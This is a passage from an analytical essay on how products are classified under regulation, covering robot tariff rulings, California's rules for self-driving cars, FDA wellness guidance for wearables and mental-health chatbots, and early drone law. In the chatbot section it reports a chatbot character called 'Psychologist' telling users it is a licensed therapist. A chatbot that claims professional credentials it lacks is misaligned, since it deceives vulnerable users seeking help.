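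BASIC therefore helped Sony's console pass the test for a computer, but the console was still not classified as one. The High Court's account of the facts contains no finding about why Sony put the interpreter on the disc. If the purpose was to save duty, this was a more respectable tactic than Ford's rear seat, because customers kept the interpreter and could use it. But the interpreter showed only what the console could do, and the classification depended on what the console was mainly for. By 2006 the parties were arguing about whether Britain had validly revoked the June 2001 ruling, and Sony's lawyer told the Court of Appeal that the company did not want the classification decided.

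### One buyer's plans for a general machine

In November 2025, Faraday Future, a California electric-car company, asked Customs to classify four robots made in China by AgiBot. Two were humanoids, the larger 169 cm tall and weighing 69 kg, and two were robot dogs. Faraday said it would use them only to receive visitors, guide tours, and explain its vehicles and the principles of robotics, a much narrower use than Sony or SoftBank had described.

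In *The tariff classification of robotic platforms from China* (2025), U.S. Customs and Border Protection considered heading 9023 for Faraday's two humanoids and two robot dogs, although the company had not proposed a heading. Faraday had acknowledged that the robots were commercial products that users could program for tasks beyond demonstration. The larger humanoid could plan a route, avoid obstacles, and grasp and deliver objects. One dog could carry 8 to 10 kg over rough ground and was suited to inspection, security and emergency work. Even the simpler dog, meant for teaching, could carry added equipment and perform as entertainment. Customs put all four robots in heading 8479, the same heading as Pepper.

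Intended use decided the PlayStation case but did not help Faraday, partly because the two headings are worded differently. A console used mainly for games counts as a video game even if it can do other things, whereas a machine with any other suitable use falls outside heading 9023. The other reason is that Sony and Engineered Arts had described the market for a product, while Faraday described what one buyer planned to do with it. If Customs had accepted that plan, identical robots would have fallen into different categories depending on who imported them, and officials would have had to check years later that the robots were still giving tours.

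### Two Hyundai robots and a rolling assistant

A maker might try to qualify a robot for a narrow tariff heading by limiting what its software allows it to do. Customs has taken such a limit into account. On September 18, 2023, it ruled on two wheeled robots from Hyundai. Both navigated by themselves, worked indoors and had no arms, so they looked fairly similar for tariff purposes.

The B1 was a flat platform for moving materials. It came without a program, and buyers could write their own for factories, warehouses or laboratories. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of mobile robot from South Korea* (2023) placed it in the subheading for industrial robots. The S1 carried food to restaurant tables. In *The tariff classification of a serving robot from South Korea* (2023), Customs placed it in the "other" subheading of heading 8479, observing that Hyundai had programmed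 it solely for food service, that nobody could reprogram it for other uses, and that people had to move the trays on and off.

How much programmability affects classification is still unclear. AgiBot's robots are also programmable, and Customs described one of the robot dogs as suitable for industrial settings. But it put them in the same "other" subheading as the restaurant robot, without discussing the subheading for industrial robots.

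Samsung's Ballie went to a different chapter. Ballie is a small sphere on wheels that projects video onto walls, controls household appliances and answers questions with a large language model. Samsung proposed heading 8543, the residual heading for electrical machines, and in U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of a personal assistant robot from Vietnam* (2025) officials agreed. They noted that the wheels were Ballie's only mechanical feature and that it had no arms or other articulating parts. Pepper also rolls around and talks, so its moving joints may be what makes it a mechanical appliance instead of an electrical one. (Sixteen days earlier, in *The tariff classification of a learning robot from Korea* (2025), Customs had used heading 8543 for an educational robot.)

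| Robot and year of ruling | Category | General duty |
|---|---|---|
| RoboThespian, 2009 | Demonstration apparatus (9023) | Free |
| Pepper, 2020 | Machines not specified elsewhere (8479) | 2.8% |
| Hyundai B1, 2023 | Industrial robots, within 8479 | 2.5% |
| Hyundai S1, 2023 | Other machines, within 8479 | 2.5% |
| Ballie, 2025 | Electrical machines not specified elsewhere (8543) | 2.6% |
| AgiBot robots, 2025 | Other machines, within 8479 | 2.5% |

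Only RoboThespian was classified outside the residual headings, and its maker had described it as having a single use. A list organized by function has no obvious place for a machine whose function depends on its program. If a heading requires exclusive use, the machine's other abilities disqualify it. If several headings fit equally well, the final tie-breaking rule selects the one that comes last in numerical order, so the result depends on how the list is arranged. A British official pointed out in 2001 that this rule, too, would have put the PlayStation under the video game heading.

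A residual heading ensures that every machine can be classified, but it gives little information about what the machine is. The European regulation on the PlayStation 2 also classified a push-button soap dispenser, placing it in subheading 8479.89, the international six-digit code that Customs later used for Pepper and the AgiBot humanoids.

### When the subheading became expensive

Hyundai gained nothing in 2023 from having one robot called industrial and the other not, because both paid 2.5%. By December 2025 the general rate was the smallest part of Faraday's bill. On top of it, the AgiBot robots owed 10% under a duty on Chinese goods from March 2025, another 10% under the "reciprocal" tariffs, 25% under a duty on Chinese products in that subheading, and 50% of the value of their aluminum. Let *a* be aluminum's share of a robot's value, and suppose the reciprocal duty applies only to the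 remainder. The total rate is then

2.5% + 10% + 25% + 50% × *a* + 10% × (1 − *a*) = 47.5% + 40% × *a*

If a tenth of the value is aluminum, the total rate is 51.5%, or $51,500 on a $100,000 robot, of which the general rate accounts for only $2,500. Faraday would still have owed the two 10% duties under heading 9023, because they applied to the robots as products of China. The 25% duty and the aluminum duty depended on lists of tariff codes, so an importer now has to check both a subheading's general rate and which lists it appears on.

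Parts of this structure have since changed. The president revised the metal duties in April 2026, according to the White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper*. The rate became 50% for products made of the metals, 25% for products that tend to consist mostly of them, and temporarily 15% for fixed industrial machinery and power equipment. In June he cut the rate on some other equipment to 15% until the end of 2027 and created a 10% rate for certain capital equipment whose steel or aluminum is at least 85% American by weight. Annexes list the products by subheading, according to Thompson Hine's *President Trump Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Aluminum, Copper and Steel Imports* (2026). A machine's classification can therefore change its metal duty by far more than the 0.1 percentage point difference between Ballie's and AgiBot's general rates.

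The United States may also impose tariffs specifically on robots. In September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robotics and industrial machinery threaten national security. White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery* explains that the president can restrict imports after such an investigation, and that this one had to finish by May 2026. Restrictions on "robotics" would have to define the word, which would give importers of programmable machines a reason to dispute the definition.

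Lawmakers can also create a new category for machines that do not fit the existing ones. The next edition of the Harmonized System, which takes effect in January 2028, adds six headings and 428 subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* (2026). The customs broker A.N. Deringer reports that three of the new headings are for human vaccines, other vaccines and dietary supplements.

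Countries can subdivide the international codes without waiting for a new edition, and China has done this for robots. Pandaily's *China Adds Multiple New Robot Tariff Codes in 2026 Tariff Adjustment* (2025) reports a new code for "intelligent bionic robots", with a standard duty of 0%, and two for cleaning robots. The bionic robot code gives versatile machines their own category, much as the EU AI Act separates general-purpose models from systems built for one task. It also invites new disputes, because companies shipping robots to China will want them classified under this code wherever a neighboring code carries a duty.

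## Driverless cars: autonomous vehicle or driver assistance?

Customs officers classified robots largely by the purpose their makers sold them for. California's rules for cars that steer themselves depend on whether a person has to watch the road, and for years the state has mostly accepted the manufacturer's answer. A company that says a person has to watch avoids the permit, the reports and the limits that apply to driverless cars.

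### The SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering association, publishes the standard scale of driving automation, known as J3016. It has six levels:

- **Level 0:** a person drives, though the car may give warnings or brake in an emergency.
- **Level 1:** the car controls either steering or speed.
- **Level 2:** the car controls both, but the driver must watch the road and step in whenever necessary.
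- **Level 3:** the system does all the driving in certain conditions, and a person must take over when it asks.
- **Level 4:** the system also copes with its own failures in those conditions, so nobody has to be ready to take over.
- **Level 5:** the system can do this wherever a human could drive.

A level records how the maker intends the person and the system to divide the work, not how well the car drives. According to J3016, no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level, so the maker's design intent decides it. A prototype Level 4 system is still Level 4 while an employee sits behind the wheel in case it fails, though to someone on the sidewalk it may look just like a Level 2 car.

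### What California attaches to Level 3

California draws its legal line between Levels 2 and 3. Since a 2024 amendment, the state's Vehicle Code has used the term "autonomous vehicle" for Levels 3, 4 and 5, according to the text on LegiPlex. A company that tests such a car on public roads needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

The current rules, in the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, require the company to show that it can pay $5 million in damages, certify that its test drivers are competent, and describe its safety case, a structured argument that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company may carry members of the public during testing but may not charge them. The application costs $3,600 for up to ten vehicles and 20 drivers, plus $50 for each further batch of that size, so a fleet of 16 cars with 40 drivers would cost $3,650.

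The reporting requirements for California permit holders matter more than the permit fee. In 2016, permit holders had to report every crash and every disengagement (each time a person took over from the software) to the state, and the public could read the reports. Waymo, the self-driving company created by Google, had disclosed 29 accidents since 2010, according to Thanawala (2016) in *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*. Uber did not have to release any crash information about its tests in Pittsburgh. Thanawala observed that operating without a permit arguably gave Uber a competitive advantage.

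### Uber's sixteen Volvos

Uber and the DMV argued privately for three months before their dispute became public. In September 2016 Brian Soublet, a DMV lawyer, saw an online video of what appeared to be a self-driving Uber in San Francisco. He asked Anthony Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving program, whether the software had been driving. Levandowski answered that the vehicle's logs showed a person in control, according to The Drive's *Emails Show Uber Argued With CA DMV for Months*. In an email quoted by Gizmodo Australia, he objected that "getting a permit reinforces the misperception that we are an AV".

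Uber nevertheless promoted the cars as self-driving. On December 14 it began offering San Francisco customers rides in Volvo SUVs, each with an employee behind the wheel. It had not applied for the permit, which cost $150 at the time, according to ITS International's *California grants Uber driverless car permit, releases autonomous vehicle regulations*.

The version of the statute on LegiScan defined autonomous technology as technology able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". It excluded cars with driver-assistance features, such as adaptive cruise control and park assist, if those features could not drive the car without a person's control or monitoring.

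In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski argued that Uber's cars could not drive without monitoring and therefore fell outside the definition of an autonomous vehicle. He compared Uber's technology with Tesla's Autopilot and other makers' traffic-jam features, which thousands of Bay Area cars already had without a permit. He said he had asked the DMV how Uber's technology differed and had received no explanation.

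Soublet's answer, reprinted in Etopia News' *DMV chief counsel warns Uber about operating self-driving cars* (2016), relied on Uber's purpose. The company had announced that the rides would help it improve its technology, so he concluded that it was testing autonomous vehicles. Twenty other companies were testing 130 vehicles under permits. He did not discuss the word "monitoring" or the exclusion for driver assistance. Two days later, Neri and Tigno wrote for the state's Attorney General in *Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber* (2016) that they would seek an injunction unless Uber removed the cars from the roads.

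Uber's reading fits the words of the definition, but under it the testing permit would have covered almost nothing, because prototypes generally need someone to watch them. That is why the state required trained test drivers. The comparison with Tesla was harder to answer, because Tesla had announced two months earlier that all its new cars carried the hardware for full self-driving, so Uber was not the only company working toward a driverless car.

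After one of its Volvos rolled through a red light outside the Museum of Modern Art, Uber also cited the incident as evidence that its cars needed constant monitoring, and therefore no permit. By that reasoning, a company would not need a permit as long as its software drove badly.

The DMV stopped the service without settling the definition of an autonomous vehicle. On December 21 it revoked the registrations of 16 cars because Uber had not properly marked them as test vehicles, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*. The DMV's director offered to speed up a permit application, but Uber trucked the cars to Arizona the next morning. Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads", VOA reported.

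Uber backed down within three months. In March 2017 the California DMV gave it a permit for two Volvos and approved 48 backup drivers, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*. That month the DMV also proposed to define "autonomous mode" so that it applied "with or without a natural person actively monitoring the driving environment". Uber had argued that its cars were exempt because they were supervised. The DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* (2020) addressed this argument more directly, defining a test vehicle as one whose technology performs the driving task but needs a test driver or remote operator to supervise it continuously.

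The exclusion for driver assistance remained, and officials still relied on companies to say when it applied. Otto, Uber's truck unit, told the DMV that its trucks in California used only driver assistance. CCJ's *Uber fires star engineer, tells California it’s not violating autonomous driving laws* reports that a DMV spokeswoman repeated this explanation in an interview.

Uber let its California permit lapse in March 2018, according to Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018). Earlier that month one of its test cars had killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the backup driver was looking away from the road.

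### Tesla's letters and the names of its features

Tesla made much the same argument to California as Uber had, with more success. In late 2020 it was testing a feature that could steer through city streets and make turns, part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving Capability". In November Eric Williams, a Tesla lawyer, wrote to the DMV that the feature was Level 2 and would remain so in its final release, because the driver would have to supervise it. In January 2021 Elon Musk, the chief executive, told investors he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year.

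The two statements could both be true if Williams was describing the next release and Musk a later one. But buyers were paying for the car Musk described, not the one in the letter that the DMV was regulating. In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its position, partly because of videos of drivers using the feature dangerously, but it did not reclassify the cars.

The state challenged Tesla's product names instead. In 2022 the DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and asked for the suspension or revocation of its licenses to make and sell cars in California. A separate state law, in force since January 2023, bars carmakers from giving a driver assistance feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. Bishop (2022), in *Tesla can no longer use the term "FSD" (Full Self-Driving) in California*,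 prematurely concluded that this law would end Tesla's use of the name.

In December 2025 the DMV adopted an administrative law judge's finding that the marketing was misleading, but it gave Tesla time to correct the marketing before any suspension of sales. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving", and it now stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing. It avoided the suspension, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026). In Europe, Tesla renamed the feature "Tesla Assisted Driving" after German objections, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The feature is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States.

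The case brought Tesla's advertising closer to what the company had written in its letters, but it did not change the cars' Level 2 classification. If anything, having "Supervised" in the name makes that classification easier to defend.

Tesla's taxi service relies on the same classification. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, has its own permits for autonomous vehicles. Tesla held none of them in December 2026, according to *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？* (洗车日, 2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese news site. Tesla's Bay Area cars carry human safety drivers and operate under the kind of charter permit limousine companies hold. They have served San José airport since October 2025. If the DMV treated them as autonomous test vehicles, Tesla could not charge for the rides.

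Elsewhere, Tesla wants its cars classed as autonomous vehicles. In August the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) authorized it to run up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" in and around Las Vegas during the first year of its permit. Tesla already carries passengers without safety drivers in Austin, Texas, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉申请内华达州Robotaxi运营许可* (2026), which cites the company's reports to shareholders.

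### California's 2026 rules

In April 2026 the DMV replaced its definitions. Having a person monitor the car no longer affects whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle, so Uber's argument no longer works for any car with a Level 3, 4 or 5 system. The DMV is also no longer limited to a company's letter when it decides whether a car has such a system. It may use any relevant information, including demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the news media.

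The wording still leaves Tesla room to argue that its cars are not autonomous vehicles. The draft definition, as explained in the California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), covered vehicles "capable or designed with the goal of" driving without a person's control or monitoring. The final text requires that the car be *capable* of driving that way and keeps the words about goals in a separate sentence about Levels 3 to 5. A company with unfinished software could say that its goal is Level 4 but that the car is not yet capable of driving unmonitored. The DMV could answer that the second sentence expressly includes goals. The text supports either reading, and a court may have to choose between them.

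The rules also changed what a permit holder must do. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a maker of ordinary-sized vehicles must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, and another 50,000 without one, before it can apply for commercial deployment. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when its car breaks a traffic law. The DMV dropped disengagement reports, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies now report takeovers that follow a system failure. The Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements for robotaxis did not change, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

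A permit also gives the state more control over the company. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). When a car is Level 2, the DMV has no such permit to restrict. It had to use vehicle registrations against Uber, and it used advertising law against Tesla.

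### One ride to the airport

Consider a paid ride from a San Francisco hotel to San José airport. The passenger sits in the back and a company employee sits behind the wheel. The software does all the steering and braking, and the employee never touches the controls. The company's obligations to the state depend on what it is building:

| | Level 4 system under test | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
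| Permit | DMV testing permit | Ordinary charter permit |
| Fare | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Safety case for the DMV | Required | Not required |
| Takeovers after a system failure | Company reports them to the DMV | No report to the DMV |
| Car runs a red light | Notice to the manufacturer | Ticket to the driver |

The passenger might notice only the fare. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have criticized this dependence on design intent because it lets a company escape rules for testing by calling an unfinished driverless system Level 2. The other people on the road face the same software either way. (A seller of health gadgets has a similar choice when it states an intended use, as does an employer that keeps a person nominally in charge of hiring software.)

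The reply is that a supervised car is a different product. If the employee falls asleep on the freeway, a finished Level 4 car should keep driving, or stop safely if something fails. The maker of a Level 2 car has promised neither, and its argument that the car is safe depends on the person staying awake. Levandowski relied on this difference when he said that trained operators made Uber's cars no different from any other car on the road. The distinction also keeps the law workable, because a rule that ignored the driver's role could require permits for ordinary family cars with good lane keeping.

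But drivers who have a duty to watch the road do not always watch it. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP Investigates* reports that a 22-year-old from Sacramento whose Tesla hit a patrol car told authorities he had fallen asleep while the car was in self-driving mode. He used the car as if it were a robotaxi, although it required a driver to watch the road.

The reply is strongest for a car whose maker expects the owner to keep supervising it. It is weaker for the airport ride if the company employs the safety driver and plans to eliminate the job. The driver is then little evidence of what the vehicle is for, like the rear seats that Ford planned to scrap. The comparison is imperfect, since a taxi company may need years and much better software before it can remove the driver. Still, the Nevada authorization and the Austin service are the kind of outside evidence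 that the DMV may now consider.

Even a correct classification can be hard to apply on the road. Suppose the car runs a red light and a police officer pulls it over. In comments on the draft rules, San Francisco's transportation agency, SFMTA (2025), asked how the officer would know whether to cite the manufacturer or the driver. An indicator inside the car might show whether the software is on during the stop, but the driver could have switched it off after the car ran the light.

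## Health gadgets and chatbots: medical device or wellness product?

California infers a car's category largely from its maker's plans, while American medical law makes the seller's purpose part of the definition of a medical device. An instrument, machine or similar product is a medical device if its seller intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or functions of the body, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) paper *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA can require a device's maker to register, follow manufacturing rules, report problems and submit evidence before selling it.

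### How officials read intent

A federal regulation tells officials to look for "objective intent". They can infer it from what the company says, how it designed the product and how it distributes it. A disclaimer therefore counts as evidence but does not settle the question. An app that plays music to "soothe and relax" is not a device, according to FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), because relaxation is not a claim about disease. If the seller claimed that the same music treated an anxiety disorder, the app would be one. (The EU AI Act gives a similar role to a system's "intended purpose".)

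Most fitness gadgets and apps avoid FDA review in one of two ways. In December 2016 Congress excluded software intended for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" from the definition of a device, as long as it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA also has a policy of not examining low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices. This policy covers hardware too, but it only states what officials intend to enforce, and they can change it.

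### WHOOP's blood-pressure feature

WHOOP sells a fitness wristband by subscription. In May 2025 it added Blood Pressure Insights, which estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning from heart rate and blood flow during sleep. The wearer first calibrates it with an ordinary cuff. WHOOP says it trained the model on more than 32,000 sleep sessions and checked the results against clinical readings. The FDA had already cleared the band's electrocardiogram feature as a medical device, but WHOOP did not seek clearance for Blood Pressure Insights.

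The FDA met the company twice before sending it a warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), in July. The agency argued that a blood-pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so a company that sells one intends it for diagnosis regardless of the label. It had cleared other monitors as devices although their labels did not mention diagnosis either. It also cited the feature's gauge, which marked a target range in green, yellow and orange, and the promise of "medical-grade health & performance insights" on a web page.

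WHOOP replied that the feature showed members how sleep, stress and training affected their bodies, and compared it to respiratory rate, which wearables display without clearance. In *We Stand by Our Blood Pressure Insights Feature*, the company also relied on disclaimers in the app and at sign-up. In August it told the FDA that the product was outside the agency's authority, according to Android Central's *Whoop stands firm against FDA pressure over Blood Pressure insights tool*, and it kept the feature running.

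The argument from inherent association mattered most, because if it was right, no change of wording could help WHOOP. Karow (2026), in *WHOOP, There It Is*, objects that it would also make a bathroom scale a medical device, since weight is inherently associated with obesity. This is a good objection to the general principle, but it is less persuasive about risk, which the FDA raised separately. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so a falsely low reading could reassure someone who needs treatment, while a slightly inaccurate scale is unlikely to do comparable harm.

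The agency's reading of WHOOP's marketing was uneven. The company had written that "higher blood pressure may be an indicator of poor sleep". Officials said this would suggest to users that high blood pressure was causing their poor sleep, which reverses the company's claim. Karow adds that "higher" can mean higher than usual for that person rather than above a clinical threshold.

Other parts of the marketing did hurt WHOOP. Karow calls "medical-grade" the fatal phrase and notes that the company sold the feature in its top subscription tier alongside its FDA-cleared features. WHOOP also conceded in its launch article that the effects of blood pressure on sleep and performance "are not well understood", which made the wellness purpose harder to defend.

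Less than a month before the letter, the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told a House committee that he wanted all Americans to use wearables (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, *Blood Pressure Rising*, 2025). WHOOP also appealed to him publicly. Karow expected the appeal to fail and later wrote that she had been wrong.

### The January 2026 guidance

On January 6, 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review. A product with a non-invasive sensor may now show blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen saturation if the seller intends the figures solely for wellness. The product must not substitute for an authorized device or guide treatment. It also loses its wellness status if its advertising or interface refers to a specific disease or a diagnostic threshold, or describes the product as "medical grade". One of the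 FDA's examples, a wristband that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, closely resembles WHOOP's.

A product that measures blood pressure can now be either a medical device or a wellness product, depending on what the seller says it is for, although the FDA's guidance still lists blood-pressure monitors among the products that are not for general wellness. If a claim mentions a chronic disease, the seller must say that a healthy habit "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it.

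Under these rules, a company that displays blood-pressure values must validate them, yet it may not advertise clinical accuracy. If a reading is far too high, the app may suggest seeing a health professional, but it may not call the reading abnormal or name the condition it might indicate. This wording keeps the product out of review but makes the warning less informative for the people who need it most.

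The FDA does not treat a product that pierces the skin as low risk, even if its seller makes only wellness claims. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that this applies to a glucose monitor with tiny needles.

The FDA closed the WHOOP case in June. In *WHOOP, Inc*, Krueger (2026) wrote that the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", given the company's changes and the new guidance. She did not list the changes or decide whether the feature was a device. A WHOOP spokesperson called the changes "purely visual" in Fierce Biotech's *FDA drops blood pressure device enforcement against Whoop*, and PhoneArena described the company as "mainly relabeling the tool". Will Ahmed, WHOOP's chief executive, wrote that many experts had told the company its only option was to remove the feature, according to SGB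 Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*.

The relabeling worked largely because the FDA had changed where it drew the line between wellness products and medical devices. Under the argument in the warning letter, relabeling a blood-pressure estimate did not change what it was. Karow reports that two competitors, Aktiia and Apple, instead obtained clearance for blood-pressure and hypertension features in 2025, which lets them make medical claims that WHOOP must avoid.

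### One conversation, four products

Officials can check a blood-pressure band's readings against those of a cuff, but a mental-health chatbot produces conversation, and sellers can describe the same conversation in very different ways. For example, a user might type that she cannot sleep and dreads going to work. The chatbot might sympathize, suggest a breathing exercise and ask whether the outcome she fears is likely.

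| Sold as | Sample claim | Likely status under FDA rules |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | "Treats anxiety disorder" | Medical device |
| Coaching | "Helps you manage stress" | Wellness product |
| Companionship | "Always here to talk" | Probably not a device |
| Entertainment | "Chat with a fictional psychologist" | Probably not a device |

Officials could still disregard the last three claims if the design or the rest of the marketing suggested that the product was intended for treatment. They have seldom had to decide this. By November 2025 the agency had authorized more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health. Sellers offered most mental-health apps as wellness products that the agency had not reviewed.

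Earkick, whose chatbot is a cartoon panda, shows how easily a company can move between these descriptions. The app offered sympathy, breathing exercises and ways to reframe negative thoughts. At first its co-founder, Karin Andrea Stephan, was content for users to call this therapy but did not want to "go out there and tout it", the AP reporter Perrone wrote. The website said the app did not provide medical care or treatment. Gulf Today's *AI chatbots are here to help with your mental health* (2024) reported that Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School thought a company really worried about such use would be more direct and say "This is just for fun".

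Users then began writing "therapist" in their reviews, and Earkick adopted the word so that the app would appear in searches. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 Earkick had changed its description again, from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Rewriting the website cost almost nothing, but Earkick lost the customers who search for a therapist. Losing such customers is probably the main drawback of relabeling for any similar company, and it explains why Earkick used the word while it seemed safe.

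A chatbot can also make claims that its seller did not write. CalMatters' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits* (2026) describes a character named "Psychologist" that presents itself as an expert in empathy and active listening. A company can call its service entertainment throughout its website while a character on it tells a user that it is a licensed therapist. A court or regulator applying a test based on the seller's words must then decide whether the chatbot's words count as the seller's.

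### The FDA's advisers meet

On November 6, 2025, the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental-health devices built on generative AI. The chair excluded broadly available AI tools from the discussion, although speakers told the committee that many people already used them for psychological support. Members instead considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for treating adults with major depression.

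According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), committee members saw benefits in a therapy chatbot for patients who could not get or would not accept ordinary therapy, but they wanted strong trials and monitoring after sale. They grew more concerned when the FDA changed the scenario, first removing the prescription and then letting the chatbot diagnose people by itself. They also asked for precise definitions to separate therapy from wellness.

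The public speakers disagreed about whether anyone could write such definitions. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash for stress and relationship problems, argued that wellness products like Ash were low risk and that existing guidance was sufficient. When a committee member asked how the company kept wellness apart from medical use, Hull pointed to repeated notices that Ash could not diagnose users and that they should combine it with professional care. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research center, replied in effect that there was no real boundary, because the categories overlap and a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

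Andrew Trister of Verily, a health technology company, proposed a scale of autonomy modeled on the SAE levels for cars. The committee liked the idea, and FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records agreement that a common taxonomy would be an important first step. A scale could clarify how much a clinician supervises a chatbot. But the SAE levels depend on what the maker intends, so copying them would not by itself stop a company from choosing a convenient description.

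### Illinois bans AI therapy

Illinois had already taken a different approach. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, signed in August 2025, bars companies from providing or advertising therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioral health. Under that definition, the chatbot that answered the sleepless user might be providing therapy even if its seller called it a coach.

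The law exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", so what the seller says about a product matters again. A book of breathing exercises clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot that replies to a person's own troubles counts as "materials". Stephan called parts of the law "very muddy".

The exception for self-help material could also have a perverse effect. Illinois bars licensed therapists from letting AI interact with clients in "therapeutic communication", which includes offering empathy in response to distress. But if a chatbot qualifies as self-help material, a company with no therapists may sell one that offers the same empathy.

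Companies responded differently to this uncertainty. Earkick changed its wording but stayed available in Illinois. Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban* reports that Ash blocked users there and that the state investigates in response to complaints. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* found that Earkick and another app, Youper, later disappeared from app stores without explanation. The two had reported more than 3 million users combined. Nothing shows that the new laws caused their disappearance, but their users received no notice or referral to other care, which a clinic would have had to arrange.

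Seven states had banned AI therapy chatbots by November 2026, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). A California bill, described by Ibarra in CalMatters, would regulate wording more directly by banning the advertising of chatbots as therapy. Pennsylvania, which is not among the seven, used an older kind of law when it sued Character.AI over chatbots that posed as psychiatrists, alleging the unlicensed practice of medicine (Ruttenberg, 2026, *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License*). A state that brings such a case does not have to prove that the chatbot is a medical device.

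### Does the test reward careful wording?

Critics of intended use can point to both WHOOP and Earkick. A wristband that reads too low is equally wrong under either label, and a chatbot that mishandles a suicidal message does the same harm whether its seller calls it a therapist or a friend. If the duties depend on the description, a company with a good lawyer can offer nearly the same product with fewer duties and has less reason to find out whether it works. Researchers at Dartmouth ran a randomized trial of their therapy chatbot, Therabot, and reported strong improvements in depression and anxiety, but a company that sells similar conversations as self-care can skip such a trial.

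The argument for the test is that one based on function alone would cover far too many products. Bathroom scales, running watches and relaxation recordings all bear on some disease, and reviewing them would cost money without making many people safer. Small companies would suffer most. At the November meeting, the head of CooperSoft, a small company, described the regulatory and financial hurdles such companies already face, and another executive complained of long review cycles. The way a product is described can also change how people use it. A buyer who reads that a band is for training may not use it to decide whether to take blood-pressure pills.

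Much therefore depends on whether people use a product as its label suggests. The FDA cited WHOOP users who monitored their hypertension despite the disclaimers but, as Karow notes, did not say how many. The case for relying on labels looks weaker for chatbots, because the user chooses the subject. Someone who opens a companionship app to chat about her day may end up describing a panic attack. Repeated reminders may not help much either, since a speaker from the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts.

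The 2026 guidance partly addresses the critics' concerns for wearables, because a company must validate values that look clinical and keep the sensor outside the skin, regardless of how it labels the product. The guidance sets no comparable condition for how a wellness chatbot must respond to a user in crisis.

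## Drones and AI chips built to sit just under a legal limit

WHOOP kept its blood-pressure feature partly by changing how it presented the readings. Such changes help less when lawmakers define a category by a number, such as a drone's weight, because describing the product differently doesn't change the number. Firms have to redesign the product to stay under the limit, and makers of drones and AI chips have done so with less than 2% to spare.

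### From "aircraft" to 250 grams

The first prominent American dispute over small drones was about the definition of "aircraft". In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam glider around the University of Virginia to shoot a promotional video, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sought a $10,000 fine for reckless flying. In March 2014 an administrative law judge, Patrick Geraghty, dismissed the case because he held that the rule against reckless flying did not cover model aircraft. He reasoned that the FAA's reading would make a paper plane an aircraft too. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed him that November, because the regulations defined an aircraft as a device used for flight in the air and made no exception for small or unmanned ones. Pirker then settled the case for $1,100.

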